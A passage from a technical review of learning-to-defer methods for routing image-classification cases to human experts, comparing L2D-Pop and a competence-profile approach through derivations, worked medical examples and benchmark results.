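Each simulated expert knew something about four of the 20 groups. Within each of the four, the expert was always right on three of the five original classes and right with probability p on the other two. The expert guessed on the remaining 16 groups. For example, an expert might always place lions, tigers and wolves among the large carnivores but often put bears and leopards somewhere else. The labels in the context set give only the group, so the system has to find this pattern in the pictures.

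The neural process with attention did better than the plain one, and its lead over fine-tuning was larger. Each context set had 100 cases, or about one for each original class. If the program drew them uniformly at random, any given class would be missing from about 37% of context sets. If tigers were missing, for example, the network would have to estimate an expert's skill on them from answers about other animals that look similar.

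The experiment also helped attention by giving the rejector its own image network, whose features training could adjust to make better use of the context set. In the main experiments, the classifier and rejector shared a network, and the context set did not influence its features. Training a classifier to name only the group does little to preserve the features that distinguish a lion from a bear, so attention might help less when added to a shared network.

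### How long adaptation takes

Tailor and colleagues timed each method on the 20-group task, measuring one round of training and a full pass over 5,000 validation images:

| Method | One round of training | Prediction on 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Average expert | 40.5 s | 9.8 s |
| Fine-tuning | 40.5 s | 248.4 s |
| Neural process | 148.9 s | 14.6 s |
| Neural process with attention | 163.3 s | 15.1 s |

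Fine-tuning adds about 0.4 seconds each time the model adapts to an expert. It was 17 times slower than the plain neural process at prediction in a test that drew a new expert and a new context set for every batch of eight images. This required 625 adaptations, which added 239 seconds in total. The delay would hardly matter in a clinic where the radiologist changes once per shift. It matters more for a content platform that sends each post to a different moderator, although it too could store the adjusted last layer for each person.

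The neural processes unavoidably take about four times as long to train. They add only 2 to 3% more weights, so the extra time must come mainly from processing context sets along with the ordinary training cases.

### When there is no context set

Sometimes a new expert starts work before any of their answers have been recorded. The fine-tuning version can then take no gradient steps and treat the newcomer as an average expert. The neural process has no such default, because every expert in its training came with a context set.

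In a test on CIFAR-10, Tailor and colleagues replaced the expert representation with zeros, and the classifier then kept nearly 99% of the cases. They argue that this is appropriate because not deferring is safe when the system has no information about the expert.

Whether it is safe for the system to keep nearly every picture depends on the experts. Tailor and colleagues give the overlap probability, p, in this test as 0.95 and call that the most diverse setting, but elsewhere in the paper 0.95 is the least diverse and 0.1 the most. If p was 0.1, the average expert was right on at most about 27% of pictures, and keeping nearly everything was close to ideal. If p was 0.95, any expert would have been right at least 95% of the time, and the system should have deferred every picture on which the classifier was less than 95% sure. In a hospital, many people would consider it incautious for a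 system to read nearly every scan itself because it had no recorded decisions from a new radiologist.

Another data set or training run could also give a different result, because the all-zero input never occurred in training and nothing in the loss determined the network's response to it. Tailor and colleagues suggest training a separate average-expert system for newcomers without a record. Another option would be to blank out the context set for a fraction of training cases, so that the network learns to fall back on the average expert.

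### How new were the new experts?

The 2024 experiments give less evidence about unseen experts than they appear to. Five of the ten test experts had also supplied training answers, so about half of the test cases went to an expert seen in training. Ramgolam and colleagues used the same split.

Many of the new experts were probably copies of old ones as well. On HAM10000 each expert has one speciality out of seven classes, and the overlap probability is the same for everyone. Two experts with the same speciality are therefore identical apart from chance. If the program draws specialities independently, the probability that a new expert matches at least one of the ten training experts is

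$$1-\left(\tfrac{6}{7}\right)^{10}\approx 0.79$$

For CIFAR-10, with ten classes, the same calculation gives 65%. Tailor and colleagues don't report either figure, and both assume independent draws. The README doesn't say how the program picks specialities. The paper describes sampling classes "without replacement", which most naturally means that one expert can't have the same class twice. It can't mean that no two experts share a class on HAM10000, which has ten experts and only seven classes. If it meant that on CIFAR-10, the ten training experts would cover all ten classes and every new expert would be a copy of one of them.

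Under the independence assumption, only about 11% of HAM10000 test cases and 17% of CIFAR-10 test cases involve an expert whose speciality was absent from training. The published averages could therefore look good even if the system handled those experts badly.

The traffic-sign experiment is more demanding. There are over 960,000 ways to choose five signs out of 43, so a new expert almost never has the same set as a training expert. Still, under the same assumption, about 71% of a new expert's specialities would also belong to at least one training expert. The CIFAR-100 experiment has even more combinations. Results on these two tasks are therefore better evidence that the network can combine what it learned about different experts. In the later CIFAR-10 comparison, any two experts who are each right on eight of the ten classes must share at least six of those classes.

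None of this contradicts what Tailor and colleagues set out to show, since their theory assumes that new experts come from the same population as the old ones. But when each expert has one speciality, a network can do well by matching each context set to one of a few types of expert from training, without learning to estimate the skills of someone who fits none of them. *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* reports that L2D-Pop's learned representations can overfit to the kinds of expert seen in training.

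## Can the rule avoid depending on which classes an expert knows?

Joshua Strong and colleagues argue that L2D-Pop overfits because its deferral rule becomes tied to the classes that the training experts knew. They posted the first version of their paper in February 2025 as *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer*. A reworked version appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026 as *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts*, so the two versions' criticisms of L2D-Pop are not independent.

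### How the shortcut arises

An appendix to the 2025 version describes a network that learns to defer when the expert is strong on class 3. Suppose class 3 is melanoma, and the only training experts who beat the classifier are good at melanoma. The network could learn the general rule of checking how good an expert is on the classes the lesion might belong to. It could instead put a large weight on the part of the expert representation that records correct answers on melanoma. Both rules fit the training experts equally well, so the training data doesn't favour the general one.

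The general rule and the shortcut give different decisions when a newcomer is strong on class 5, say a rare tumour, and weak on class 3, melanoma. For a probable class 5 lesion, the general rule defers to the newcomer, but the shortcut keeps the case because the newcomer's record on class 3 is weak. The network may also put some weight on class 5, but training included no expert whose strength there should have changed the decision, so that weight could have almost any value.

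L2D-Pop's encoder can come to depend on which classes an expert knows because class 3, for example, always enters it as the same learned list of numbers, and later layers can learn to respond to that specific list. The 2026 version describes this as processing class signals "in fixed coordinates" and treats it as an architectural flaw that more careful training wouldn't reliably remove.

### The symmetry argument

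The proposed cure rests on the fact that the number assigned to a class is arbitrary. If a hospital's software listed melanoma as class 5 and the rare tumour as class 3, no patient should get a different reader as a result. An online summary of *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* sets out the formal results, which give an argument in four steps:

1. Rename the classes consistently, in the true labels, the classifier's outputs and the expert's answers. The optimal decision stays the same.
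2. For general values of its weights, an encoder like L2D-Pop's does not have this property. Renaming the classes can change its decision.
3. Such an encoder is therefore vulnerable when a new expert has a familiar pattern of strengths on different classes.
4. The architecture should make it impossible for the decision to depend on class names.

The first step follows from the optimal rule, which compares the expert's chance of being right with the classifier's top probability. If an expert's skill depends only on the class, and a_k is the expert's accuracy on class k, the expert's chance of being right is Σ η_k a_k. Renaming the classes reorders the terms of this sum without changing the total. It also reorders the classifier's probabilities without changing the largest one, so the comparison gives the same result.

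The third step needs more explanation, because the arrival of a new dermatologist isn't a consistent renaming of the classes. Melanoma is still class 3 and the classifier is the same, but the expert's strengths have changed, so the best decision on a given lesion may well change too. The symmetry links different lesions. Suppose the system has learned to defer when the classifier gives melanoma a 60% probability and the expert is right on 90% of melanomas. Swapping the names of classes 3 and 5 throughout turns this into a case where the classifier gives the rare tumour a 60% probability and the expert is right on 90% of rare tumours. A rule that ignores names must treat the two cases alike if the remaining probabilities and accuracies also match, so the system can apply what it learned from melanoma specialists to its first specialist in rare tumours.

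The fourth step is a design choice more than a deduction. The second step shows that an encoder with fixed coordinates can break the symmetry, but not that a trained one always will. With enough varied experts, training on the population loss would move L2D-Pop towards the optimal rule, which already has the symmetry. Building the symmetry in is most justified when there are ten training experts and many classes, because the data then cover few of the possible combinations. The summary of the 2026 version lists other ways to get the symmetry: randomly renaming the classes during training, which would stop "class 3" from having a stable meaning, and using more elaborate encoders that reorder their outputs whenever their inputs are reordered.

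### What the symmetry leaves out

The proofs cover only consistent renaming. If a new expert's strengths differ from those seen in training in some other way, for instance moderate skill on all classes instead of strength in one, no renaming turns the new expert into an old one, and the rule has to extrapolate, as before. The summary of the 2026 version lists partial remapping as an open problem, along with shifts that affect the expert and the classifier differently.

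Shifts of the latter kind are likely to be common, because classifiers aren't equally reliable on every class. Suppose the classifier is right 80% of the time when it predicts a harmless mole with probability 0.8, but only 60% of the time when it predicts a rare tumour with the same probability. An expert who is 70% accurate on both should take the predicted tumours and leave the predicted moles to the classifier. A rule that uses only the 0.8 and the expert's accuracy has to make the same decision in both cases. L2D-Pop's rejector, which also uses the image's features, could learn that the classifier is overconfident about rare tumours. A fully name-blind rule avoids the shortcuts but also loses this useful class-specific knowledge.

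The same goes for misclassification costs. The system loss counts every mistake equally, so classes are interchangeable in it. A hospital that considers a missed melanoma much worse than an unnecessary biopsy would have to attach those costs to the classes, keep them matched when the classes are renamed, and give them to the rejector as inputs.

### From counts to a competence profile

Identity-Free Deferral replaces L2D-Pop's learned encoder with a tally. For each class, it counts the context cases n that belong to the class and the number t that the expert got right. The expert's true accuracy on the class is unknown, so the method represents it as a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a number between 0 and 1. The starting distribution, or prior, is Beta(u, v), and the counts update it to

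$$\mathrm{Beta}(u+t,\;v+n-t)$$

This is the Beta-Binomial model. Writing U and V for the two updated numbers, the mean and variance are

$$\mu=\frac{U}{U+V},\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{UV}{(U+V)^2(U+V+1)}$$

Take a dermatologist who got 9 of 10 melanomas right, 4 of 10 harmless moles, and 2 of 5 lesions of other kinds. With a prior of Beta(1, 1), which treats every accuracy as equally likely at the start, the profile is as follows:

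| Class | Record | Updated distribution | Mean μ | Variance σ² | Standard deviation σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 9 of 10 | Beta(10, 2) | 0.833 | 0.0107 | 0.103 |
| Harmless mole | 4 of 10 | Beta(5, 7) | 0.417 | 0.0187 | 0.137 |
| Other | 2 of 5 | Beta(3, 4) | 0.429 | 0.0306 | 0.175 |

The prior pulls each mean towards one half, so 9 correct out of 10 gives a mean of 0.83 instead of 0.90. If the dermatologist had got 90 of 100 melanomas right, the mean would be 0.89 and the standard deviation 0.03. So the profile, unlike L2D-Pop's average, records how much evidence there is. A class missing from the context set keeps the prior's mean of 0.5 and standard deviation of 0.29.

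This step uses no network. A person could fill in the table by hand from a list of true labels and answers, and the dermatologist could check it. The step doesn't use the images either, so blurred context images can't distort the profile, whereas L2D-Pop has to encode them.

Because the profile leaves out the pictures, it also can't record differences within a class, such as the earlier dermatologist's errors on dark skin. According to the summary of the 2026 version, Strong and colleagues argue that in medical imaging experts differ mainly by class. The rule can't detect cases where this isn't true.

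### The six numbers

The profile itself still lists the classes in a fixed order, so passing all of it to the rejector would bring the shortcut back. The method therefore selects two classes by their role. One is the class that the classifier considers most probable for this case. The other is the class on which the expert has the highest estimated accuracy. The rejector receives three numbers for each role, according to the summary of *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts*, and the 2025 version also has six inputs. Suppose the dermatologist above is on duty and the classifier gives a lesion a probability of 0.28 for melanoma, 0.62 for a harmless mole and 0.10 for something else:

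| | Classifier's top class (harmless mole) | Expert's best class (melanoma) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's probability | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Expert's mean accuracy | 0.417 | 0.833 |
| Variance of that accuracy | 0.0187 | 0.0107 |

A small network turns these six numbers into the deferral score. It never receives the name of either class.

Renaming the classes does not change the values read off at the classifier's top class and the expert's best class. Suppose the list melanoma, mole, other becomes other, melanoma, mole, with each name moved along one place. The classifier's probabilities change from (0.28, 0.62, 0.10) to (0.10, 0.28, 0.62), and the expert's means from (0.833, 0.417, 0.429) to (0.429, 0.833, 0.417). The top class moves from second to third in the list, and the expert's best class from first to second. The values at these positions are still 0.62 and 0.28 for the probabilities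 and 0.417 and 0.833 for the means, and the two variances are also unchanged. By contrast, a rule that deferred whenever the first mean exceeded 0.8 would have deferred before the renaming and kept the case afterwards.

The same table also describes a newcomer with the reverse record, who correctly identified 4 of 10 melanomas and 9 of 10 harmless moles. For this expert's case, the classifier gives a lesion a 62% probability of being melanoma and a 28% probability of being a mole. The top class is now melanoma and the expert's best class is mole, but the six numbers are identical, so whatever the rejector learned from melanoma specialists applies unchanged to the mole specialist.

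This scheme has a small gap in how it handles ties. An expert with perfect scores on equal numbers of cases from four classes has four best classes. If the software picks the first in the list, the rule again depends on which classes the expert knows. Ties are most likely when context sets are small and experts are good.

The six numbers also leave out a lot when there are more than two classes, and sometimes when there are only two. On the earlier lesion, which was 62% likely to be melanoma, dermatologist A (right on 90% of melanomas, 50% of moles and 40% of the rest) had a 74% chance of being right. A dermatologist D who is also right on 90% of melanomas but on only 10% of everything else would have a 60% chance. The classifier has a 62% chance, so the case should go to A but not to D. But all six numbers are about melanoma, because it is both the classifier's top class and each dermatologist's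 best class. If A and D have the same melanoma record, the rejector receives the same numbers for both and can't defer to one but not the other, whatever loss it was trained on.

### A loss without extra expert answers

L2D-Pop trains on the expert's real answer to each training case. That takes a lot of labelling, and Identity-Free Deferral avoids it by using only the context sets. On a training case with true label y, it consults the profile to judge how well the expert would have done. The weight it uses is a lower confidence bound, a deliberately cautious estimate that subtracts some multiple λ of the standard deviation from the mean and never goes below zero:

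$$L_y=\max(0,\;\mu_y-\lambda\sigma_y)$$

With λ = 1, the dermatologist who got 9 of 10 melanomas right has a lower bound of 0.73 on that class, and one who got 90 of 100 right has 0.86. Using the lower bound is meant to stop the system from deferring too much to an expert whose good record is due to luck.

The 2025 version already trains with a lower confidence bound. The summary of the 2026 version gives the loss as follows, with b for the expert's estimated best class:

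$$-\log q_y\;-\;L_y\,\mathbf{1}\{b=y\}\,\log q_\perp$$

This loss has the same form as Mozannar and Sontag's, except that the second term appears only when the true label is the expert's best class. For the dermatologist in the table, the loss rewards deferral on a melanoma with a weight of 0.73. It gives no reward for deferring on a harmless mole, though the dermatologist classifies about two in five of them correctly.

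### What the loss leads to with unlimited data

The derivation below is new here and does not come from Strong and colleagues. It uses the same method as for the single-expert loss. Fix an expert and average the loss over many training cases that look like x. The true label is k with frequency η_k, so the deferral term appears with frequency η_b, and the average is

$$-\sum_k \eta_k\log q_k\;-\;\eta_b L_b\,\log q_\perp$$

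The shares that minimise this are again proportional to the weights:

$$q_k=\frac{\eta_k}{1+\eta_bL_b},\qquad q_\perp=\frac{\eta_bL_b}{1+\eta_bL_b}$$

As the context set grows, the standard deviation shrinks to zero and L_b approaches a_b, the expert's true accuracy on their best class. The deferral share is then proportional to η_b a_b, the probability that the case belongs to the expert's best class and the expert gets it right.

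The optimal rule uses the whole sum, Σ η_k a_k, but the loss keeps only one term, η_b a_b. Since η_b can't exceed the classifier's top probability and a_b can't exceed 1, their product can't exceed the top probability. The two are equal only when the expert is perfect on the class the classifier favours. A finite context set rules out equality, because the mean of a Beta distribution with a positive prior is always below 1. A network that minimised this loss perfectly and deferred whenever the deferral score was highest would therefore never defer.

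The limited inputs don't cause this, because three of the six numbers are enough for the rejector to reach the minimum if the classifier's probabilities are accurate. Those three are the classifier's probability for the expert's best class and the mean and variance for that class. The three numbers about the classifier's top class add nothing unless it is also the expert's best class.

Suppose a generalist is right on 90% of melanomas, 92% of harmless moles and 90% of everything else. On the lesion with probabilities of 0.62, 0.28 and 0.10 for those classes, the generalist has a 91% chance of being right and the classifier 62%, so the case should be deferred. But because the generalist's best class is harmless moles, by two points, the loss gives deferral a weight of only 0.28 × 0.92, or 0.26, against 0.62 for melanoma. If the two-point advantage had been on melanoma instead, the weight would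 have been 0.57, although the generalist's real chance of being right would hardly have changed. In a context set with ten cases per class, luck alone could determine which class appears to be the expert's best.

The loss is exactly right for one sort of expert, someone who knows one class and is always wrong on the others. The sum then has only one term. Such an expert can't beat an ideal classifier, so never deferring doesn't reduce accuracy. The further an expert is from this extreme, the more of their skill the loss leaves out.

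### Does this contradict the paper's theorems?

The symmetry results still hold. Renaming the classes moves the expert's best class and its probability together, so the product η_b a_b stays the same and the rule that minimises the loss is invariant. Invariance removes a particular kind of error, but it doesn't guarantee that the remaining decisions are good, since rules that always defer or never defer are also invariant.

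An appendix to the 2025 version proves that the training weight tends to the expert's true accuracy as the context set grows. The derivation uses this limit to replace L_b with a_b. The limit makes the retained term accurate but does not restore the missing ones. The method also cannot rely on Mozannar and Sontag's consistency proof, even though it uses the same softmax form. Their proof requires the weight of the deferral term to average out to the expert's overall chance of being right on the case, with every class contributing, and this fails when the term is restricted to one class.

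A trained system can still defer in practice, because real networks don't reach the minimum and errors in the class scores may leave the deferral score highest for some cases. In an illustration in the 2025 version, the system defers when the classifier is confident and its predicted class is the expert's speciality. The derivation partly explains this pattern, because the deferral score comes closest to the highest class score in such cases. The optimal rule is more likely to leave them to the classifier, since a confident classifier is hard for an expert to outperform.

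### Why the ranking can still be useful

Instead of deferring only when the deferral score is highest, a system can rank cases by the gap between the deferral score and the best class score, then defer as many from the top as the experts have time for. According to the summary of the 2026 version, its experiments vary the threshold in this way to cover a range of deferral budgets. A deferral score that is always too low then does no harm, as long as the cases are in a sensible order.

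At the minimum of the loss, the order depends on the ratio of η_b a_b to the top class probability. The table applies this to dermatologist A and four lesions, each with a 0.10 or 0.01 probability of being something else:

| Melanoma / mole probabilities | Ratio used for ranking | A's chance of being right | Classifier's chance | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 / 0.28 | 0.90 | 73.8% | 62% | +11.8 points |
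| 0.97 / 0.02 | 0.90 | 88.7% | 97% | −8.3 points |
| 0.28 / 0.62 | 0.41 | 60.2% | 62% | −1.8 points |
| 0.02 / 0.97 | 0.02 | 50.7% | 97% | −46.3 points |

If A has time for two of these four lesions, the ranking sends A the two probable melanomas. Expected accuracy over the four is then 80.4%, compared with 79.5% for the classifier alone and 73.9% if the system picked two at random. The best choice of two would give 82.0%. The ranking does much better than random choice mostly because it does not send A, who is poor at moles, the mole the classifier is confident about.

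Its weakness is in the first two rows. When the classifier's top class is also the expert's best class, the probability cancels out of the ratio, leaving only the expert's accuracy. A lesion classified with 62% confidence therefore ties with one classified with 97% confidence, although deferring helps in one case and hurts in the other. This ordering is better at finding cases the expert will get right than cases where the expert is needed, so it should look better when judged by accuracy on deferred cases than by the whole system's accuracy.

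The ranking can also choose among several experts. The summary of the 2026 version describes routing each case to the expert with the largest gap. Suppose every expert is right with probability s on one speciality and with a lower probability g on everything else. An expert's chance of being right is then g + (s − g)η_b, which rises with the probability of their speciality, as the loss's score does. The system therefore picks the expert most likely to be right from a pool of equally good specialists, but it can fail badly if the pool also includes the generalist from above. On the lesion that is 62% likely to be melanoma, dermatologist A scores 0.56 and the generalist 0.26, so the case goes to A, who has a 74% chance of being right, instead of to the generalist, who has a 91% chance.

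### Keeping the symmetry without the restriction

The loss can take an expert's other classes into account without breaking the symmetry. If the training weight were L_y on every case, instead of only on those from the best class, the average weight on deferral would be Σ η_k L_k. With large context sets, this approaches Σ η_k a_k, the quantity in the optimal rule. The change would need no more expert answers, since the profile already covers every class. The rejector still couldn't tell dermatologists A and D apart from its six inputs, so it would have to treat both as an average of the two.

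A seventh input would remove that obstacle. To compute it, the system multiplies the classifier's probability for each class by the expert's estimated accuracy on that class, then adds up the results. The total doesn't depend on the order of the classes, and it directly estimates the expert's chance of being right. For the dermatologist who got 9 of 10 melanomas right, the total is 0.68 on the lesion that is 62% likely to be melanoma, so the system should defer that case. It is 0.53 on the lesion that is 62% likely to be a mole, so the classifier should keep that one. A system could compare this total with the classifier's top probability and do without a trained rejector. It would then depend heavily on the accuracy of the classifier's probabilities, and a trained rejector might still help by correcting them.

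## How well do the rules transfer to a different population of experts?

In one set of simulations in *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer*, by Strong and colleagues, L2D-Pop lost 8 to 18 points of accuracy when the experts came from a new population, while a method using competence profiles lost at most 3. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts*, by the same group, tested both methods with real annotators, and neither lost more than about a point. The results probably differ so much because the new experts in the simulations were far less like the training experts than the real ones were.

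### Two scores, averaged over every deferral rate

Both comparisons rank cases by how strongly the system favours deferring them, then vary the share of cases that go to the expert, from none to all. At each deferral rate ρ, the system accuracy S(ρ) is the share of all cases that end up with the right answer. The expert accuracy D(ρ) is the share of deferred cases that the expert gets right. Writing C(ρ) for the classifier's accuracy on the cases it keeps, the two are related by

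$$S(\rho)=\rho\,D(\rho)+(1-\rho)\,C(\rho)$$

The reported scores are the averages of S and D over all deferral rates, which are the areas under their curves:

$$\int_0^1 S(\rho)\,d\rho\qquad\text{and}\qquad\int_0^1 D(\rho)\,d\rho$$

The two scores can favour different rules. Take dermatologist A and the four lesions from the ranking example. The profile method's loss puts the two probable melanomas first, including the one the classifier is already 97% sure about. Ranking by the gain from deferral would put the uncertain mole second instead. (The two melanomas tie in the first ranking, and the table assumes the uncertain one goes first.)

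| Lesions deferred | S, probable melanomas first | D, probable melanomas first | S, largest gain first | D, largest gain first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.5% | – | 79.5% | – |
| 1 | 82.5% | 73.8% | 82.5% | 73.8% |
| 2 | 80.4% | 81.3% | 82.0% | 67.0% |
| 3 | 79.9% | 74.2% | 79.9% | 74.2% |
| 4 | 68.4% | 68.4% | 68.4% | 68.4% |
| Average | 78.1% | 74.4% | 78.4% | 70.8% |

Ranking by gain is better for patients and has slightly higher average system accuracy. But its average expert accuracy is 3.6 points lower, because it sends the dermatologist a harder case. System accuracy is therefore the better measure for choosing a rule.

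Averaging over all deferral rates also hides some large differences. All rules give the same result when the expert takes every case, and only the classifier matters when the expert takes none, so two systems with equally good classifiers can differ only at the rates in between. If the gap between them rose linearly from zero to a peak and then fell linearly back to zero, an average gap of 10 points would mean a peak of 20. A clinic that can refer only 15% of its cases would need the figure for that rate, which could be well above or below the average.

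The score depends heavily on the experts. If a system deferred cases in random order, its average accuracy would be halfway between the classifier's and the expert's. A score can therefore fall in a new population just because the new experts are less accurate. Comparing how much two methods' scores change when both are tested with the same experts removes much of this effect.

Neither score tests whether the system defers the right number of cases on its own. A rule whose deferral scores were all too low would get the same average as a rule with correct scores if both ranked the cases the same way. These results therefore wouldn't reveal the weakness in the profile method's loss, which never favours deferral at its minimum. In practice, though, trained systems defer too much if the training weight uses the plain mean instead of the lower confidence bound, according to the summary of *Identity-Free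 Deferral For Unseen Experts*.

### New experts with new specialities

The 2025 experiments used four sets of medical images: skin lesions from HAM10000, microscope images of blood cells, retinal scans and scans of liver tumours. All the experts were simulated specialists. For the out-of-population tests, Strong and colleagues made sure that no new expert specialised in the same class as a training expert. They repeated the tests with ten cohorts of experts.

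With an overlap probability of 0.2, meaning that experts were usually wrong outside their speciality, the average system accuracy was as follows:

| Data set | L2D-Pop, in-population | L2D-Pop, out-of-population | Profile method, in-population | Profile method, out-of-population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | .74 | .65 | .76 | .75 |
| Blood Cells | .82 | .65 | .82 | .83 |
| Retinal OCT | .70 | .62 | .69 | .69 |
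| Liver Tumours | .84 | .66 | .85 | .82 |

For experts like those in training, the methods perform about equally. The profile method is two points ahead on one data set and one point behind on another. For experts with new specialities, it leads by 7 to 18 points. It scores almost as well with these new experts as with the familiar kind, so the difficulty of working with newcomers doesn't by itself explain the gap.

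L2D-Pop's out-of-population scores are close to those of the average-expert baseline, so the context set was no longer helping it much. The baseline is itself weak here because it learned to defer the cases that the training experts were good at, and the new experts had different specialities. A rule that deferred fewer of those cases might have done better than both.

The gap shrinks when the overlap probability is 0.8, mostly because mistakes about an expert's speciality lower accuracy less. If specialists are always right within their speciality and right with probability p elsewhere, their accuracy on any set of deferred cases is between p and 1. Two rules can therefore differ in expert accuracy by up to 80 points when p is 0.2, but only 20 when p is 0.8. A small gap among near-generalists doesn't mean that L2D-Pop has learned to recognise new specialities.

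In the skin-lesion experiment by Tailor and colleagues, roughly four out of five new experts probably had the same speciality as a training expert, whereas none did in the 2025 out-of-population tests. A real hospital's next hire is likely to have some strengths found among the training experts and some that are new.

The results fit the shortcut explanation, that L2D-Pop ties its rule to particular classes, but they don't establish it. The small number of experts in the training populations, only two to six, could also be the cause. With two, the encoder has only two patterns of skill to learn from, and almost any flexible network would struggle to interpret a third. A useful control would train L2D-Pop with randomly renamed classes and change nothing else. If most of the loss disappeared, the shortcut explanation would be much stronger.

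### More realistic simulated experts

The version published at ICLR 2026 uses more realistic simulated experts, and L2D-Pop's disadvantage becomes much smaller. An expert's accuracy now depends on the individual image as well as the class. The experiments include stable specialists and variable specialists, whose accuracy differs sharply between classes. They also test two forms of L2D-Pop, the plain neural process and the one with attention.

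Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results from papers, lists average system accuracy for skin lesions. With variable specialists from the training population, both forms of L2D-Pop score 78% and the profile method scores 80% (*Learning to Defer on HAM10000 ID*). With out-of-population specialists, L2D-Pop scores 73% and the profile method 77% (*Learning to Defer on HAM10000 OOD*). L2D-Pop therefore loses five points and the profile method three, a difference of two points. In the 2025 version, the difference was eight points on the same images.

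The change is greater for blood cells. The summary of *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* reports that with variable specialists, the two forms of L2D-Pop fall from 77–78% to 74%, while the profile method falls from 81% to 80%. L2D-Pop therefore loses 2 to 3 points more than the profile method, compared with 18 points more in the 2025 version.

With stable specialists, the methods are nearly equal. On skin lesions, they all score 86% in-population, and L2D-Pop drops to 84% for newcomers from outside the population. Even a system with a fixed output for each expert scores 85% in-population, so learning which expert is on duty adds little here.

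The profile method's lead looks larger when measured by expert accuracy. For out-of-population variable specialists on skin lesions, Wizwand lists expert accuracy of 69% for the profile method and 60–61% for L2D-Pop, a lead of eight points or more, compared with four for system accuracy. The leads differ partly because expert accuracy counts towards system accuracy only in proportion to the share of cases deferred. The profile method also tends to defer cases that the expert will get right, which would widen its lead in expert accuracy.

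The new simulations are a weak test of how much a competence profile loses by ignoring differences between images. According to the summary, they favour L2D-Pop because its attention mechanism can pick up these differences, which would make the profile method's lead more impressive. But L2D-Pop made little use of any such advantage. With attention, it did no better than the plain form on skin lesions, and at most one point better on blood cells.

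Another hospital may also have different images, for instance from an older scanner. According to the summary, the profile method outperformed the alternatives at every level of added image noise, for both kinds of population. This makes sense because its profiles don't use the context images, but the method still depends on the classifier's probabilities for the new case, which noise can distort.

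### Real annotators

ImageNet-16H is a set of human-labelled photographs in 16 categories, with varying amounts of added noise. Each cell in the next table gives the average system accuracy first for annotators who resemble those in training (from Wizwand's *Learning to Defer on ImageNet-16H ID*), then for annotators who don't (from Wizwand's *Learning to Defer on ImageNet 16H OOD*).

| Noise level | L2D-Pop, plain | L2D-Pop with attention | Profile method |
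|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 75% → 74% | 72% → 73% | 76% → 76% |
| 110 | 69% → 68% | 68% → 67% | 72% → 71% |
| 125 | 62% → 63% | 59% → 61% | 64% → 66% |

L2D-Pop never loses more than a point with the out-of-population annotators. At the highest noise level, both of its forms and the profile method score higher with them. The profile method's expert accuracy also rises at that level, from 69% to 74%, which suggests that these annotators were better at reading very noisy pictures.

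The profile method still does best in every row. It leads the better form of L2D-Pop by an average of 2.0 points in-population and 2.7 points out-of-population, so most of its advantage is present even when the population hasn't changed. The remaining 0.7 points could be due to better transfer, but that difference is too small to mean much when every score is a whole number.

This makes it hard to treat the 2025 losses as a forecast. They show what can happen when newcomers have specialities that no training expert had, and a system for such a setting should cope with that, but they don't show how often real experts differ in this way. People who label everyday photographs probably find many of the same pictures difficult, so two groups of them may not differ much. The small losses could mean that L2D-Pop transfers well between real populations, or that these two populations were barely different.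 Each annotator's accuracy on each category would help to decide between these explanations.

The in-population results offer some evidence that describing a real person from a context set is useful. A system with a fixed output for each expert scored 66%, 62% and 54% at the three noise levels, 7 to 9 points below plain L2D-Pop. But that system has no output for someone new, so it is a weak baseline. An average-expert system would have been a more informative comparison. For the out-of-population annotators, Wizwand lists no system that ignores who the annotator is, so the results don't show how much the context set helped with them.

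### What simulated experts leave out

The 2025 simulations define an expert's speciality by class, and a competence profile records accuracy by class, so the profile captures almost everything that matters about these experts. A dermatologist who reads melanoma well on pale skin and poorly on dark skin would be a harder test, as would a new population that differs in something other than which classes its members know. Li and colleagues found that less experienced Chinese and Australian readers differed in typical skill and in spread, and reassigning specialities among simulated experts doesn't reproduce those differences.

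Simulated experts also have a fixed accuracy whatever cases they receive, and people may not. In an experiment in *Too Much of the Same* (2026), people labelled images in conditions that varied how often each class appeared. They did worse on whichever class was in the majority. Accuracy stayed flat throughout the task, so fatigue or a slow start is unlikely to explain the result. Inattention to rare cases is also an unlikely cause, since it should have lowered accuracy most on the minority class. Participants were not shown the correct answers during the task, which is also common in real annotation work.

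This is a problem for any rule that works by finding an expert's speciality. Suppose the system learns from a balanced context set that dermatologist A is right on 90% of melanomas, and then sends A mostly melanomas. If the long run of melanomas lowered A's accuracy on them to 70%, A's chance of being right on the lesion that is 62% likely to be melanoma would fall from 74% to 61%. The classifier has a 62% chance of being right, so the system should now keep the case, but A's learned profile would still favour deferring it. The size of this drop is invented. The experiment makes a drop plausible, although it may be smaller for trained clinicians than for ordinary participants.

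Experiments that reuse old answers have this problem even when the annotators are real people. The people who labelled ImageNet-16H saw whatever mix of pictures its creators gave them. When a researcher later varies the deferral rate, the mix of deferred cases changes, but each recorded answer stays the same. An experiment could measure how the mix affects people's answers only if the system chose the cases before people answered them.

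### Evidence beyond these two comparisons

Ramgolam and colleagues, at Adelaide and Surrey, came closest to an outside test of these results, but they generated their unseen experts the same way as the training ones. They used a cyclic pattern to choose the set of classes each expert knew. If each set on CIFAR-10 starts one class later than the last, each class is unknown to only two of the ten experts. Any five training experts would then cover all ten classes between them, so no unseen expert could know a class that every training expert lacked. Their results support L2D-Pop for new experts from the same population, but they didn't test it on a different one.

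Bary and colleagues take another approach that could avoid the problem. They don't train a rejector on experts, so their rule can't become tied to the specialities of training experts. Instead, their system uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces the classifier's single answer with a set of plausible labels. If the set leaves the case ambiguous, the system sends it to the expert who, judging by their assessment, is best at telling those labels apart. The system still needs an assessment of every newcomer, and Bary and colleagues leave unassessed experts and experts whose performance changes to future work. Their system was competitive with trained deferral methods on two data sets, but that comparison didn't measure transfer from one population of experts to another.

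Better evidence would need many people to answer the same cases, and such data are scarce. CIFAR-10H has labels from about 2,700 online workers, but each worker labeled only 200 of its 10,000 images. Montreuil and colleagues sampled 5, 10 or 20 workers for each run and filled in the missing answers with predictions based on how common each class was. Those predictions can't show which images within a class a worker finds hard. The task is also easy for people. One method in the comparison learned to defer every case and still reached about 95% accuracy, so a system can do well on this data set without much information about any individual's strengths.

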